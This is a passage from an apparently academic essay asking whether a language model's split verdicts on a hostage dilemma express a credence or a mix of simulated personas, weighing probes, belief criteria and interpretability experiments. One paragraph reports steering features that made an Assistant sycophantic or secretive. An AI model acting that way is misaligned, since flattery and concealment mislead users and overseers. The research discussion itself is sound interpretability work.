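| Rule for the credence that the killing is permissible | Result |
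|---|---|
| Probability of "permissible" alone | 0.60 |
| Probability of all words that mean "permissible" | 0.65 |
| The same, divided by the total for words of approval and disapproval | 0.70 |

They reject all three rules. The third rule leaves out "probably", even though that word expresses an opinion about the killing. There is no obvious way to combine a 5% probability of "probably" with a 60% probability of "permissible" into one degree of belief. Rewording the question would also change all the probabilities. The hostage model's 0.7 could therefore be an exact measure of what it will write but a poor measure of any credence.

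### What would count as a belief inside the model?

Kuhn's theorem covers only the course of a conversation, so evidence from inside the model might distinguish processes that produce the same transcripts. Realists about representation think we should look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

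Yetman argues that internal representations drive at least some of what language models do. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables behavior that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs.

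The hypothesis that a separate speaker is behind each one-word answer fails the first condition. The model's state just before the verdict is the same in all 1,000 samples, so it carries no information about how the samples differ. It could still represent the 70/30 mixture or a credence of 0.7, because either could vary from one dilemma to another.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: it should be mostly accurate, cohere with related representations, work uniformly across subjects and help produce the model's output. They explain that coherence alone isn't enough, because many internal structures will roughly obey the laws of probability by accident. They also acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations at all.

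Accuracy is hard to test for moral verdicts, since there is no established correct answer to the hostage dilemma. A researcher could look for a representation of permissibility using cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and rely on uniformity to extend it to hard cases. But permissibility and majority approval coincide in the easy cases, so the representation might be of public opinion instead. A value of 0.7 on the hostage dilemma would then reflect how widely people approve of the act, rather than the model's confidence that it is permissible.

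Friedman and Duede (2026) raise this worry about truth in general in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers usually train a probe, a small separate program, to predict a label such as "true" from the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" might fit the same labels about as well as "true".

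Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court without believing the client is innocent. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the behaviour. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend first studying behaviour in many kinds of conversation, then using internal methods to explain it.

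Behavioural tests aren't decisive, even if internal evidence can't fully replace them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tests whether a model's explanations reflect the structure of its choices. It starts from 500 problems that compare two options with four attributes each, then presents them in five themes and four versions of the prompt. A moral version could check whether a model that claims to care most about consent gives it the most weight in every setting.

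### Personas and confidence in the activations

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers that probes read. They can measure how far the activations point in that direction. They can also add to it or remove it and record how the output changes. This intervention matters because a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

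The search for a "truth direction" shows why quick conclusions are risky. Friedman and Duede describe an early probe that was trained on affirmative statements and failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones. Later work found a clearer direction in larger models, and intervening along it changed whether a model treated a statement as true. Another group then found two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. A probe for moral approval would need similar checks, including a test of whether it treats "not impermissible" like "permissible".

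The evidence on personas is more direct. Marks and colleagues review experiments with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. These autoencoders usually still work after assistant training, which suggests that many features keep their meaning. In a 2024 experiment, researchers found features that were active on text in which people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding these features to the activations made the Assistant behave in the same ways.

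So models have internal representations of character traits, and changing them can change what the Assistant does. That supports the general idea of the persona selection model, in which training picks out one character from many. But the experiment involved sarcasm rather than a moral theory, and the researchers injected the features themselves. It doesn't show that such features vary between samples from one prompt.

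Experiments from 2025 on how Claude writes rhyming couplets come closer to showing that a model holds several possibilities at once. As Friedman and Duede describe them, the model has internal features for possible rhymes before it reaches the end of the line. When it settles on "hat", "cat" still influences the wording. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model doesn't commit to a plan the way people do. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose a course that leaves it open. The same measurements therefore fit both a model without a settled plan and a single planner with a second choice, and moral verdicts would be open to the same dispute.

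Finding representations of both personas and confidence would not show which of them produces the split, because both accounts predict that the model has both. A model that simulates confident speakers must represent confidence to make them sound sure. A single uncertain agent that has learned from human writing will also represent many kinds of people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story, the model has to represent what each character believes. A confidence feature could likewise represent a character's confidence rather than the model's own.

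Interventions may not distinguish many confident speakers from one uncertain agent either. Suppose that removing either a persona feature or a confidence feature lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.7 to 0.5, and that removing both has the same effect. Each feature would then seem to account for the whole lean towards approval, with no natural way to decide how much each contributed. The same intervention might also be described equally well as strengthening "a speaker who judges acts by their outcomes" or as strengthening "the thought that outcomes matter most".

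A feature's side effects would help to show whether it represents a speaker or a credence. If it changed the verdict along with the tone, the claimed profession and opinions on unrelated subjects, it would seem to represent a speaker. If it changed only the verdict, the stated confidence and the response to stakes, it would more likely represent a credence. A real feature might well do some of both. No published experiment seems to have tried this on a dilemma where a model's verdicts split.
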